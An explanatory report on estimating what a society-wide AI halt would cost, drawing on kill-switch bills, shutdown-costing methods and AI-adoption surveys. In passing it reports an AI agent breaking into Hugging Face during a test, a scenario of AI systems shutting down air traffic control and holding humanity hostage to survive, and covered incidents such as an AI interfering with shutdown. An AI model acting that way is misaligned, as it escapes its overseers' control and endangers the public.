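# Estimating the economic and human cost of a society-wide AI halt

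## What a society-wide AI halt is and which costs count

An AI halt switches off artificial-intelligence systems that people and organisations already use. A society-wide halt would reach the AI in firms, public services and homes at the same time, whoever built it. It would stop the chatbots and coding assistants that people open on purpose, as well as embedded AI, which runs inside another product, process or service, often without its users noticing. Examples of embedded AI are bank software that flags odd card payments and hospital software that sorts scans by urgency. Economists have no established method for estimating the cost of such a halt, but they do have methods for internet shutdowns, power cuts, lost digital services, deaths during blackouts and closed stock exchanges. Anyone estimating the cost of a halt has to borrow from all of these, then check the result against real failures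 of shared software, such as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test that prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down. The bill was still in committee in late November. In September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, told a panel of experts to consider a kill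 switch for advanced AI. About two years earlier he had vetoed a state bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Much of the argument that followed was about whether a kill switch could work at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could come to threaten civilisation, argues that shutdown is a good safeguard if people can spot the danger in time, confine it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating an even greater hazard. Judging the last condition requires estimating the cost of a shutdown, which would itself be a hazard if hospitals, banks and food distributors relied on the systems.

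A complete halt may not be achievable. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial" but that doing the same worldwide is almost impossible. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point also says that AI runs on phones, laptops, physical networks and data centres, and that the authorities would have to find all of it first. The cost of a full halt is still worth estimating because it is the far end of a range that includes smaller halts a government could realistically order, and the same method applies to both.

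### Events that resemble a halt

A training pause stops companies from building new models but leaves existing ones running, so its cost builds slowly as lost growth. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. A pause would put some of that at risk, though probably not all, since much of the gain depends on firms learning to use existing models. A halt also shuts down the existing models, so it costs money and possibly lives from the first hour.

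American lawmakers also distinguish between halting AI development and shutting down systems in use. One bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, while the Kill Switch Act concerns systems in operation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At an event in October, Representatives Brett Guthrie and Ted Lieu rejected slowing AI development but supported a power to shut down dangerous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. They had single rogue systems in mind. If applied across society, a shutdown would be far more expensive in its first weeks than a halt to development.

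Withdrawing one model is a much smaller event than a society-wide halt, and it has already happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026)). Users could turn to competing products in the meantime. Anthropic said that the rival models GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that had worried the government.

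A fallback is what replaces the AI while it is off. It can be staff, older software, another model or nothing at all. When one model disappears, another model is usually the cheapest fallback, but a society-wide halt removes that option. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that firms should avoid unnecessary dependence on any single provider. That is sound advice for a shutdown aimed at one company, but it would not help a firm whose other providers were shut down too.

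Internet shutdowns and power cuts disrupt more than an AI halt does. During a halt, electricity and email still work, and a shop can still look up its stock in an ordinary database. But shutdowns and power cuts don't stop all AI, because a model stored on a laptop or in a factory camera can run without a connection, and a battery or generator can keep it running through a blackout. Their costs are therefore not necessarily upper limits on the cost of a halt, though for most sectors they probably come close to being so.

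### The counterfactual

The loss from a halt is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, called the counterfactual. Suppose a parcel depot sorts 1,000 parcels on an ordinary day with the help of AI. The halt falls on a public holiday, when the depot expected only 400. Staff sort 250 by hand, leaving 150 unsorted that day. The next morning they work overtime and sort 100 of these, but the senders of the other 50 have cancelled. The 100 are recapture, the part of lost output that people make up after service returns. The depot's lasting loss is 50 parcels plus the overtime. An estimator who compared the holiday with an ordinary day and ignored recapture would have reported a loss of 750 parcels.

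Nobody would order a halt without a crisis, which makes it harder to separate the cost of the halt from the damage that led to it. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a scenario in which AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks before the government loses patience and tries to take AI offline. The flights cancelled in those weeks belong in the counterfactual because they were lost before the halt began. Harm that the halt would *prevent* is best kept separate. Including it in the counterfactual would shrink the cost of the halt or even make it negative, and the figure would then mix that cost with a guess about how dangerous the AI was.

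It seems better to estimate the cost of a halt separately from the harm it avoids. The baseline for the cost should be the world as it stands at the moment of the halt, including any damage already done, with the remaining AI continuing its ordinary work. The harm avoided then counts as a benefit, multiplied by the probability that the danger was real. People can then agree on the cost however much they disagree about how likely the danger was.

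### Lost GDP, lost welfare and transfers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Economists calculate how much a halt reduces GDP by adding up lost value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a translation agency normally bills $50,000 a day and pays $10,000 of that to a layout contractor. On the day of the halt, it bills $20,000 and pays the contractor $4,000. The agency's value added falls from $40,000 to $16,000, a loss of $24,000. The contractor, who buys nothing from other firms, loses $6,000, so GDP falls by $30,000. Adding up the two firms' lost sales would give $36,000, because the contractor's $6,000 would be counted twice. Across millions of firms in long supply chains, this error can become very large.

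Welfare is a broader measure that includes everything of value people lose, whether or not money changes hands. For buyers, the central idea is consumer surplus, the value they get from a service beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI assistant and would pay up to $50 rather than lose it, so her surplus is $30. If the provider spends $5 a month on computing to serve her, it makes $15. A month's halt eliminates both amounts, a total loss of $45, but reduces GDP by at most the $20 fee. If she were using a free version worth $50 to her, she would be $50 worse off and GDP would hardly change.

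The gap between AI's value and what GDP records may be wide. The newsletter Import AI quotes a paper that puts the output of the American AI sector at roughly $250 billion in 2025 and describes the sector's growth as "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics". This is partly because prices are falling, so people use far more AI while spending only moderately more on it. The paper estimates growth of about 2,600 percent a year, but that rate should carry little weight because it depends heavily on how one adjusts for quality, and the paper presents its estimates as preliminary. Dividing the $250 billion by 365 gives about $0.7 billion a day. That is not the daily cost of a halt, because it covers only what the AI sector sells and leaves out consumer surplus and the output of firms that use AI to make something else.

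Transfers move money from one party to another without changing the total loss. Suppose the subscriber had paid her $20 in advance. If the provider keeps the money, she loses the $50 the service was worth to her and the provider gains the $5 it saved on computing, for a net loss of $45. If the provider refunds her, her loss falls to $30 and the provider loses $15, so the total is still $45. Insurance works the same way. If a firm loses $1 million and its insurer pays out $600,000, society has lost $1 million, not $1.6 million.

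Transfers still matter for fairness and politics, and a large enough one can bankrupt whoever pays it. Published figures for outages often give both economic and insured losses, so a reader can easily use the wrong one or add the two together.

### The five kinds of cost

An estimate of a halt has to cover five kinds of cost, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Output. This is the GDP that firms and public bodies would have produced, after allowing for fallback and recapture. Public services are awkward here, because many statistical offices value them partly by what they cost to run. A hospital that pays for extra shifts during a halt can look as though it produced more.

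2. Consumer loss. This is the consumer surplus that people lose on AI services, paid and free. Only the surplus belongs here, since the fees are already in output.

3. Deaths. The usual measure is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for that place and season. To set them beside money, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and American agencies use values of about that size or somewhat higher. On that scale, 200 excess deaths would count as $2 billion. It is wise to report the number of deaths as well, because readers who reject the conversion can still use the count.

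4. Financial disruption. Georgieva warns that an operational failure at a critical node of the financial system, for instance one affecting payments, trading or access to deposits, could grow into a wider loss of confidence. She was writing about cyberattacks, but customers who cannot reach their money may not care about the cause. A halt would add a channel of its own, since it would cut off the income of AI companies whose backers have borrowed heavily. The share of investment-grade bonds issued by the largest data-centre operators has risen from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, by Georgieva's figures. A fall in share prices is not itself a loss of output, and much of it only marks down future profits that the estimate may have counted elsewhere. The items to count are payments that fail, loans that banks do not make, and firms that close as a result.

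5. Restart. Systems do not all come back at once, and someone has to check them first. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic built and tested a new filter with the US Commerce Department, and on the day of the relaunch access through three large cloud companies was still on its way back. After a full halt, firms would also have to enter the records that staff had kept by hand and find out whether software built around the AI still works.

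### The missing official estimate

As of late November 2026, no government, central bank or international body appears to have made an official estimate of what a full AI halt would cost. Several published figures look like such estimates but measure something else.

The largest estimate comes from Russell, who told his audience that stopping AI by shutting down the internet could cost tens of trillions of dollars and kill thousands or even millions of people, as supply chains collapsed and food riots followed. He was speaking off the cuff, and shutting down the internet would stop much more than AI. The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so even $10 trillion is about a month of world output, and the figure makes sense only for a long shutdown.

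*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a more careful estimate of $2.26 trillion for a scenario in which AI systems seize control of energy supplies. It assumes that between 5 and 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. It multiplies the shortfall by the value of lost load, which is the cost to users of each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get, and takes the midpoint. If that unit cost stays constant, the range runs from about $1.1 trillion to $3.4 trillion. The estimate measures harm done by AI, and it covers only the missing electricity. The scenario also includes a partial halt, in which governments pull AI out of critical infrastructure while public services deteriorate, but the estimate leaves out the cost of that.

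Estimates for cloud computing, the rented data centres on which much AI runs, are at the other end. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that a cloud outage in the United Kingdom could cause losses of up to £1.7 billion (Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn*). An older study for the insurance market estimated that the failure of one top cloud provider would cost the American economy $15 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion, and possibly more than half of the loss in manufacturing (Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*). An AI halt would cause a smaller loss in one respect, because the cloud's storage and ordinary software would keep running, and a larger loss in another, because the AI in every competitor's data centres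 would stop as well, but nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

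## Specifying the halt and listing what would stop

Before estimating the cost of a halt, an estimator has to specify which AI systems stop, where, for how long, after how much notice, with which exemptions, and how service returns. The estimator then has to list the work those systems do and what could take over from them.

### How each choice moves the cost

A hypothetical retailer's support desk gets 10,000 questions a day, of which AI answers 6,000 and staff answer 4,000. When the AI stops, staff working overtime can answer 5,000, so 5,000 go unanswered. After ten days the retailer has hired and trained temporary workers who can answer 3,000 more, which leaves 2,000 a day unanswered.

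A one-day halt therefore leaves 5,000 questions unanswered. A 30-day halt leaves 90,000 unanswered, with 5,000 a day for ten days and 2,000 a day for the other twenty. Multiplying the one-day figure by 30 would give 150,000, which is far too high. The count also misses part of the cost, because a customer who will wait a day may leave for good after two weeks.

Ten days' notice would let the retailer train the temporary workers in advance, and the 30-day total would fall to 60,000. But notice also gives people time to copy a model or move it abroad, so an emergency order would probably come with very little notice.

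The retailer does much better if the halt covers only the company that supplies its AI. If the retailer can switch to a rival's model in two days, it loses 10,000 questions no matter how long the halt lasts.

The cost of a halt depends partly on where it happens, because countries rely on AI to different degrees. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used worker and firm surveys from 2025 and 2026 and found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. An estimator therefore can't simply apply one country's cost per worker to another. A country that halts alone may also lose customers to foreign firms that still have AI, but part of that loss is a transfer to other countries rather than a loss to the world as a whole.

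Exemptions can sharply reduce the losses from a halt if they cover the work where stopping would cause harm fastest, such as emergency medicine. But they only help if somebody keeps the exempt systems running. A hospital whose software calls a model in a distant data centre gains nothing from an exemption if the data centre has closed.

A slow return can cause more loss than the halt itself. Suppose the retailer's AI comes back after one day but runs at half capacity for the next week. It answers 3,000 questions a day and staff on overtime answer 5,000, which leaves 2,000 a day unanswered. That adds up to 14,000 over the week, nearly three times as many as on the day of the halt.

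### The AI Kill Switch Act as a concrete scope

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, defines a scope that an estimator can start from. It covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current U.S. cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or a programming interface and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

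These thresholds could change. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents count, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, and the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The response has to be proportionate, and could range from suspending particular accounts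 to shutting the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. Most users would lose far less by moving to an earlier version than by losing access entirely.

An order applies to "the covered entity at issue", so a halt across the whole industry would seem to need a separate order, with its own grounds, for each company. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no procedure for restarting. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to reply, with no reply counting as a refusal. The order stays in force during this process, so seven days is a reasonable short case for an estimate, though a court challenge could make the halt much longer. The company does not have to notify users until it receives the order,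 so the estimate should assume no warning. The bill does not specify whether the company must also stop serving customers abroad, which could greatly change the worldwide cost.

The penalties are up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company whose model brought in more than that could cover the fines from that revenue, although the department could also ask the attorney general to sue. An estimator should probably not assume that every company would comply within the hour.

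The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it didn't pass by then, he would have to introduce it again. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on which AI proposals should go into a final law, though some wanted companies to keep a kill switch.

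### What an order would leave running

Even if the department ordered every covered company to shut down, a lot of AI would keep working. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it and cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A cloud company that rents out access to an expensive open-weight model could still fall under the bill if it earned enough from doing so. Models that run on phones and laptops usually cost far less than $100 million to train, as do the older machine-learning systems that banks use to spot fraud and grid operators use to forecast electricity demand.

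The bill would also not cover models that a company uses only in-house. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast noted.

A broader halt would have to include all of these, and many organisations could not carry out their part of it quickly. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro. AI that an order does not cover lowers the cost of a halt because it keeps working and can also serve as a fallback for the AI that stops. For example, a software company with suitable computers could move its programmers to an open-weight model. An estimate of the cost of a complete halt has to exclude both benefits.

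### Building the inventory

Darren Guccione, the chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that organisations should identify where their critical processes use AI models, which suppliers those processes rely on, and which data and systems connect to them. An estimator can do the same for a whole sector.

The inventory works best as a list of functions, such as answering customers or checking payments. A list of AI products would miss AI built into other products, so the estimator also has to ask the organisation's suppliers about it. The estimator then records four things for each function.

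1. The share done by AI. This is the share of the work that would stop if the AI stopped. It can be much smaller than the share that AI touches.

2. How critical the function is. A useful measure is how long it can be down before serious harm follows.

3. The fallback, and how much of the normal work it can carry.

4. The time the fallback needs to start, including time to find people, train them and give them access to the right systems.

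If the fallback takes longer to start than the function can safely be down, the organisation has a gap in which serious harm is likely. The values in the table are illustrative assumptions for four imaginary organisations, except for the pace of hand-coding, which comes from survey evidence explained below.

| Function | Share done by AI | Time before serious harm | Fallback | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
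| Customer support at a retailer | 60 percent of questions | About a day | Overtime, then temporary staff, who together with regular staff answer 80 percent of questions | Hours for overtime, ten days for temporary staff |
| Software development at a software company | Half of new code | Weeks for new features, hours for urgent repairs | Developers write code by hand at about 83 percent of their usual pace | Immediate |
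| Card-fraud screening at a bank | 95 percent of decisions | Minutes | Fixed rules, such as blocking large foreign payments | Minutes if the bank keeps the rules ready, weeks if it has to rebuild them |
| Imaging at a hospital | Sorts every scan by urgency, diagnoses none alone | Under an hour for a suspected stroke | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival, and doctors phone about urgent ones | Minutes if staff have rehearsed |

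The software row shows that the amount of work AI does can be a poor guide to the loss from a halt. In a European Central Bank survey, people who used AI for coding reported saving almost eight hours a week (Cyprus Mail, *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds*, 2026). Without AI, a developer who works 40 hours would need about 48 to do the same job. If she still worked 40, her output would fall by about a sixth, even though AI had been writing half the code. A company whose AI agents work unattended would lose much more, because it would have fewer developers to take over the work.

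If banks replaced AI fraud detection with fixed rules, the costliest part of the change may be the rules' mistakes. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, averaging $50, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and worth $200 each. If the AI stops 800 of the fraudulent payments and the fixed rules stop 500, fraud rises by 300 payments, or $60,000 a day. If the rules also wrongly refuse 1 percent more of the honest payments, they block about 10,000 purchases a day, worth $500,000. Most of that $500,000 is not a lasting loss, because many of those customers will pay another way, but a traveller with only one card may be stranded.

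At the hospital, a halt would stop the AI that sorts scans by urgency, but radiologists would still read them. If 40 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes, a stroke patient's scan at the back of the queue waits about four hours. A phone call could move it to the front, but without the AI nobody would know which patient to call about.

A sector's inventory also has to show whether organisations are counting on the same fallback. If fifty retailers each plan to hire the same 500 temporary workers, only one of them can do so, and no retailer could see the conflict from its own inventory.

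An order under H.R. 9917 would mainly affect the first two rows, because chatbots and coding assistants often run on large hosted models. Most fraud screening and scan sorting would probably continue, although a hospital that uses a covered model to draft its reports would lose that help.

### What the measures of dependence miss

Few organisations have published an inventory like this, so estimators often start from surveys of AI use. Most American figures come from a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. According to their paper *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), it was the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and it has run every quarter since August 2024.

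The simplest measure is weekly use. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. This measure counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who used AI all week. The result also depends on how the question is worded. In Census Bureau data, about 55 percent of workers said they use AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*.

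The Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives a much lower number. *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in April that, by the survey's figures, fewer than 19 percent of American establishments were using AI. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts businesses rather than workers. If one firm has 100 workers and nine others have 10 each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use it but they employ 53 percent of the workers. Staff may also use AI without telling their managers, and managers may not know that the software they buy contains AI. The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the output lost in a halt unless the estimator weights each firm by its size.

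A better measure of intensity is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period as the rise in weekly use. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that respondents choose from ranges of hours, and the researchers take the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible totals. Someone who reports using AI for one to four hours on each of five days counts as 12.5 hours, the midpoint between 5 and 20. The measure is of little help in estimating what would happen without AI, since the work done in an assisted hour might have taken five minutes longer or a whole day longer.

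Time saved is the measure closest to a halt. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. By the first quarter of 2026, the savings came to 2.2 percent of all working hours, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. If this figure is taken literally, Americans would need about 2.2 extra hours for every 100 they now work. ECB researchers estimated a higher saving for the euro area, about 3.8 percent, by multiplying the median user's saving of 7.7 percent by the 48.8 percent of workers who both use AI and save time with it. The methods differ too much for the gap to show that Europeans depend more on AI than Americans do.

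Both figures may be too high, because they rest on people's guesses about their own work. They may also be too low, because a few workers save far more time than the rest. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults, found that 9 percent of workers save eight or more hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. The top answer in the Bick survey is "more than 4" hours, so a worker who saves five hours and one who saves twenty give the same answer. The ECB's calculation uses a median, which is lower than the average when a few people save a great deal. A halt would affect those few the most, and the damage would spread if other people's work depended on theirs.

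ECB researchers warned that saved time raises productivity only if workers use it to produce more. If they don't, a halt would reduce output less. For example, a worker who spends her three saved hours on longer breaks could give up the breaks and produce as much as before.

Some evidence suggests that many workplaces still have people who can do the job without AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers using AI reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations and less than 3 percent of tasks, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Richter (2026), in *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall*, reports similar findings from Google's records of how people use its own AI services. In the median occupation with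 any AI use, workers use it for 21 percent of tasks. Only 3 percent of occupations, including software testers, use it for more than three-quarters of their tasks. Colleagues who work without AI could take over during a halt, although they may already be busy.

None of these figures helps much with the fraud and imaging rows. The time-savings survey covers only generative AI, and only the hours of people who know they are using it. It would miss a bank's fraud system that checks a million payments a day but saves no respondent any time. To fill in those rows, an estimator needs suppliers' records or a supervised test in which the organisation switches the AI off for an hour and sees what stops.

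## Lost output per day: the method used for internet shutdowns

The simplest way to estimate the cost of stopped services uses a country's GDP per day, the share of its output that depends on each service, and the number of days that service is off.

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{\text{annual GDP}}{365} \times \text{dependent share} \times \text{days}$$

A country that produces $365 billion a year produces $1 billion a day. If 5 percent of that depends on the internet, a three-day shutdown costs $150 million. Researchers and campaigners use this kind of calculation to show governments what they lose when they cut off the internet during protests, elections or school exams.

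### West's formulas

The best-known version is West's *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (Brookings Institution, 2016), which covers 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 and gives a formula for each of six types. For a national shutdown, West used the "digital economy" as the dependent share. The Boston Consulting Group had projected this from internet spending and investment, at 12.4 percent of GDP in the United Kingdom, 5.6 percent in India and 1.5 percent in Indonesia. For a regional shutdown he also multiplied by the share of the population living in the region, and for a mobile shutdown by the share of people with mobile subscriptions. When a government blocked only certain apps, he replaced the digital economy with 0.23 percent of GDP, an American estimate of what free services such as Google and Facebook add to output.

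West then added 1.54 times the direct loss to the direct loss itself, because a 2009 study had found that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. In his example for the United States, GDP is $18.4 trillion and 6 percent of it is digital. One week of that digital output is about $21 billion, the multiplier adds about $33 billion, and the total is about $54 billion.

The multiplier therefore accounts for about 60 percent of every figure, and it is hard to defend for a short shutdown. It is a ratio of jobs, but West applied it to output. A café near an internet company's office may depend on that company in the long run, but it still sells lunch on the day the network goes down.

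The digital share has a different problem. It measures the size of a sector, which can differ from the output lost in a shutdown. A household's monthly broadband bill counts as digital spending, though the household will probably pay it even if the service is off for two days. A factory that takes its orders by email may add very little to the digital share, though it could stop within hours.

### Deloitte's estimate

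Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report commissioned by Facebook, gives much lower figures. It starts from studies of how much faster economies grow when people use more mobile data, reverses that effect to estimate the cost of losing mobile internet, then scales the result up to include fixed lines. The estimated cost per 10 million people per day is $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. In Deloitte's worked examples, a shutdown costs 1.9 percent, 1 percent and 0.4 percent of a day's GDP respectively.

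West's American example, a week-long shutdown costing $54 billion, equals a loss of about 15 percent of GDP for each day. At Deloitte's 1.9 percent, the same week would cost about $6.7 billion.

Neither figure was measured during an actual shutdown. Deloitte warned that its estimates might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the underlying studies measured effects over longer periods. The estimates could also be too low, because those studies looked at people using somewhat more data than before. Losing all access may do more damage per gigabyte, since a firm with slightly less data may only drop a training video, but a firm with none can't take orders.

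### CIPESA, COST and the global total

Both methods fit poorly in countries where much trade is informal. The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns* (2017) reports an objection from the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital-rights group, that measures such as online sales as a percentage of GDP could be imprecise in economies that run on mobile phones and mobile money. CIPESA's own framework also covers informal trade, worker productivity, supply chains and investor confidence. Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies* reports CIPESA's estimate that shutdowns in ten countries had cost up to $237 million since 2015, over a combined 236 days, or about $1 million a day. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) also stresses that losses continue after the connection returns, because a shutdown disrupts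 supply chains.

Most current figures come from the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), a free online calculator run by the monitoring group NetBlocks. The user picks a country, a type of shutdown and a length of time. The tool builds on West's formulas and, for sub-Saharan Africa, on CIPESA's framework. A 2021 update raised the old digital shares for the large G20 economies by 10 percent for each year since publication, and CIPESA's figures by 20 percent a year, according to NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*. At 10 percent a year, India's 5.6 percent becomes 9 percent after five years and 14.5 percent after ten, regardless of how the Indian economy has changed.

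*The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, the latest yearly report by Simon Migliano for the privacy software review site Top10VPN, uses COST to calculate a total of $19.7 billion for the year. The total covers 212 shutdowns in 28 countries, and Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of it. The total was $7.7 billion in 2024, and the record was $24.6 billion in 2022.

These totals depend heavily on how the compiler classifies events. In 2025 Russia let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load, which made most of them useless without cutting the connection. Top10VPN counted this as an outage of the affected platforms and estimated the loss at $3.73 billion, which it calls a high-level approximation. This classification accounts for almost a fifth of the world total.

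### NetLoss, a statistical alternative

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, built a calculator called NetLoss that tries to measure the effect of shutdowns from observed changes in GDP. This is hard because governments often cut the internet during unrest, which itself damages the economy. Countries with shutdowns were also already poorer, with an average GDP per head of about $7,500, compared with $23,300 in other countries.

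Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024), in *Net Loss*, describe a two-stage method for dealing with this, which they applied to 92 countries.

1. They predicted when shutdowns would happen, using elections, protests and riots, earlier shutdowns, and experts' ratings of each government's ability to cut the internet.

2. They tested whether GDP was lower when the first stage predicted a shutdown, after allowing for inflation, urbanisation, education and the age of the population.

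The method can isolate the effect of shutdowns only if the things that predict them affect GDP in no other way, which is doubtful. Riots also close shops, and if CIPESA is right that losses outlast a shutdown, last year's shutdown could lower this year's GDP directly. Tagat and colleagues say that their results are correlations and cannot show cause. They again found lower GDP with two other statistical approaches, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out zero effect.

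### One shutdown in both kinds of tool

In May 2023 Pakistan suspended mobile internet for about four days after the arrest of the former prime minister Imran Khan. Its GDP was roughly $340 billion a year, or $930 million a day. West's average digital share for developing countries is 4.9 percent, which gives a direct loss of about $46 million a day. The multiplier raises that to $116 million. Adjusting for the roughly 80 percent of people with mobile subscriptions lowers it to about $93 million a day, or about $370 million over four days. The NetLoss estimate for a Pakistani shutdown that spring, apparently the same one, was just over $17 million, according to CircleID's *Quantifying Internet Shutdowns* (2023).

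The gap is also about twenty times for India. Tagat and colleagues report that COST puts the loss from one day without internet there at $1.43 billion, while their own estimate is $67.9 million. India's GDP was about $2.7 trillion in 2020, so the COST figure implies that a shutdown destroys about a fifth of a day's output, which seems too high for a country where fewer than half of people were online.

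Some of the gap is expected. COST counts all the output it classes as digital, plus the multiplier, and does not subtract output that people recover later. NetLoss estimates the GDP still missing after people have caught up, so its figure should be lower.

The loss is also hard to detect with NetLoss. If a four-day shutdown cut each day's output by 10 percent, annual GDP would fall by about 0.1 percent, which is smaller than the revisions statistical offices routinely make.

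The calculator's formula has a further oddity. Internet Society (2025) works through a ten-day shutdown in India:

$$0.0000085 \times 100 \times \frac{\$10.19\ \text{trillion}}{365} \times 10 \times 0.35 \approx \$83\ \text{million}$$

The first number is the estimated effect of a day's shutdown, and the last is the share of India's shutdowns that year that were full national or regional cuts rather than blocks on particular services. If India had blocked no apps that year, the last number would be 1 and the estimate for the same ten days would be $237 million. It is hard to see why blocking an app in one month should lower the cost of a blackout in another.

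The published article also seems to contain an error of scale. In the main text, Tagat and colleagues say that one more day of shutdown lowers GDP by 0.003 percentage points, but in an appendix they multiply GDP by 0.003, which is 0.3 percent and a hundred times larger. Their estimate of the loss from a one-day shutdown in India is $8.0 billion in the appendix and $67.9 million in the main text.

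In June 2026 the Internet Society removed NetLoss from its website's main menu and advised caution in using it. NetLoss had estimated a cost of about $1 million a day for Iran, where press reports put the figure at $30 million to $40 million, and the Society was still looking for the cause of the discrepancy (Internet Society (2026)). Until the cause is found, NetLoss's figures should be given little weight. COST may also be wrong, and Tagat and colleagues complain that no document explains exactly how it applies West's and CIPESA's methods. West's own formulas can at least be checked line by line, and their errors mostly raise the estimated cost of short shutdowns.

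### Where the simple formula goes wrong

West assumed that all digital output stops, but in practice shops take cash and staff use the telephone. Deloitte estimated that halving internet speeds costs 0.15 percent of a day's GDP, much less than a full shutdown, although some services fail completely below a certain speed. Similarly, an order to slow an AI model down might cost far less than an order to switch it off.

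The formula also leaves out recapture, the lost output that is made up after the shutdown. Deloitte noted that people can postpone some purchases during a short disruption, but that this gets harder the longer it lasts. Recapture lowers the true loss, while CIPESA's supply-chain losses raise it. If a one-day shutdown stops $100 million of output, customers make up $60 million of it the next week and late deliveries cost another $10 million, the true loss is $50 million.

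For a long halt, the method's worst assumption is probably that loss grows in proportion to time. Morocco blocked internet calls for 182 days in West's data, and he put the loss at $320 million, or about $1.8 million a day. This assigns the same loss to the last day as to the first, although callers had had six months to find another way to talk. Top10VPN stops counting social media blocks after 365 days, since users will have moved to other platforms, so its estimate of the daily loss drops from the full amount to zero on day 366. The actual loss is more likely to be small in the first hours, while stocks and patience last, then rise steeply, then decline slowly as people adapt.

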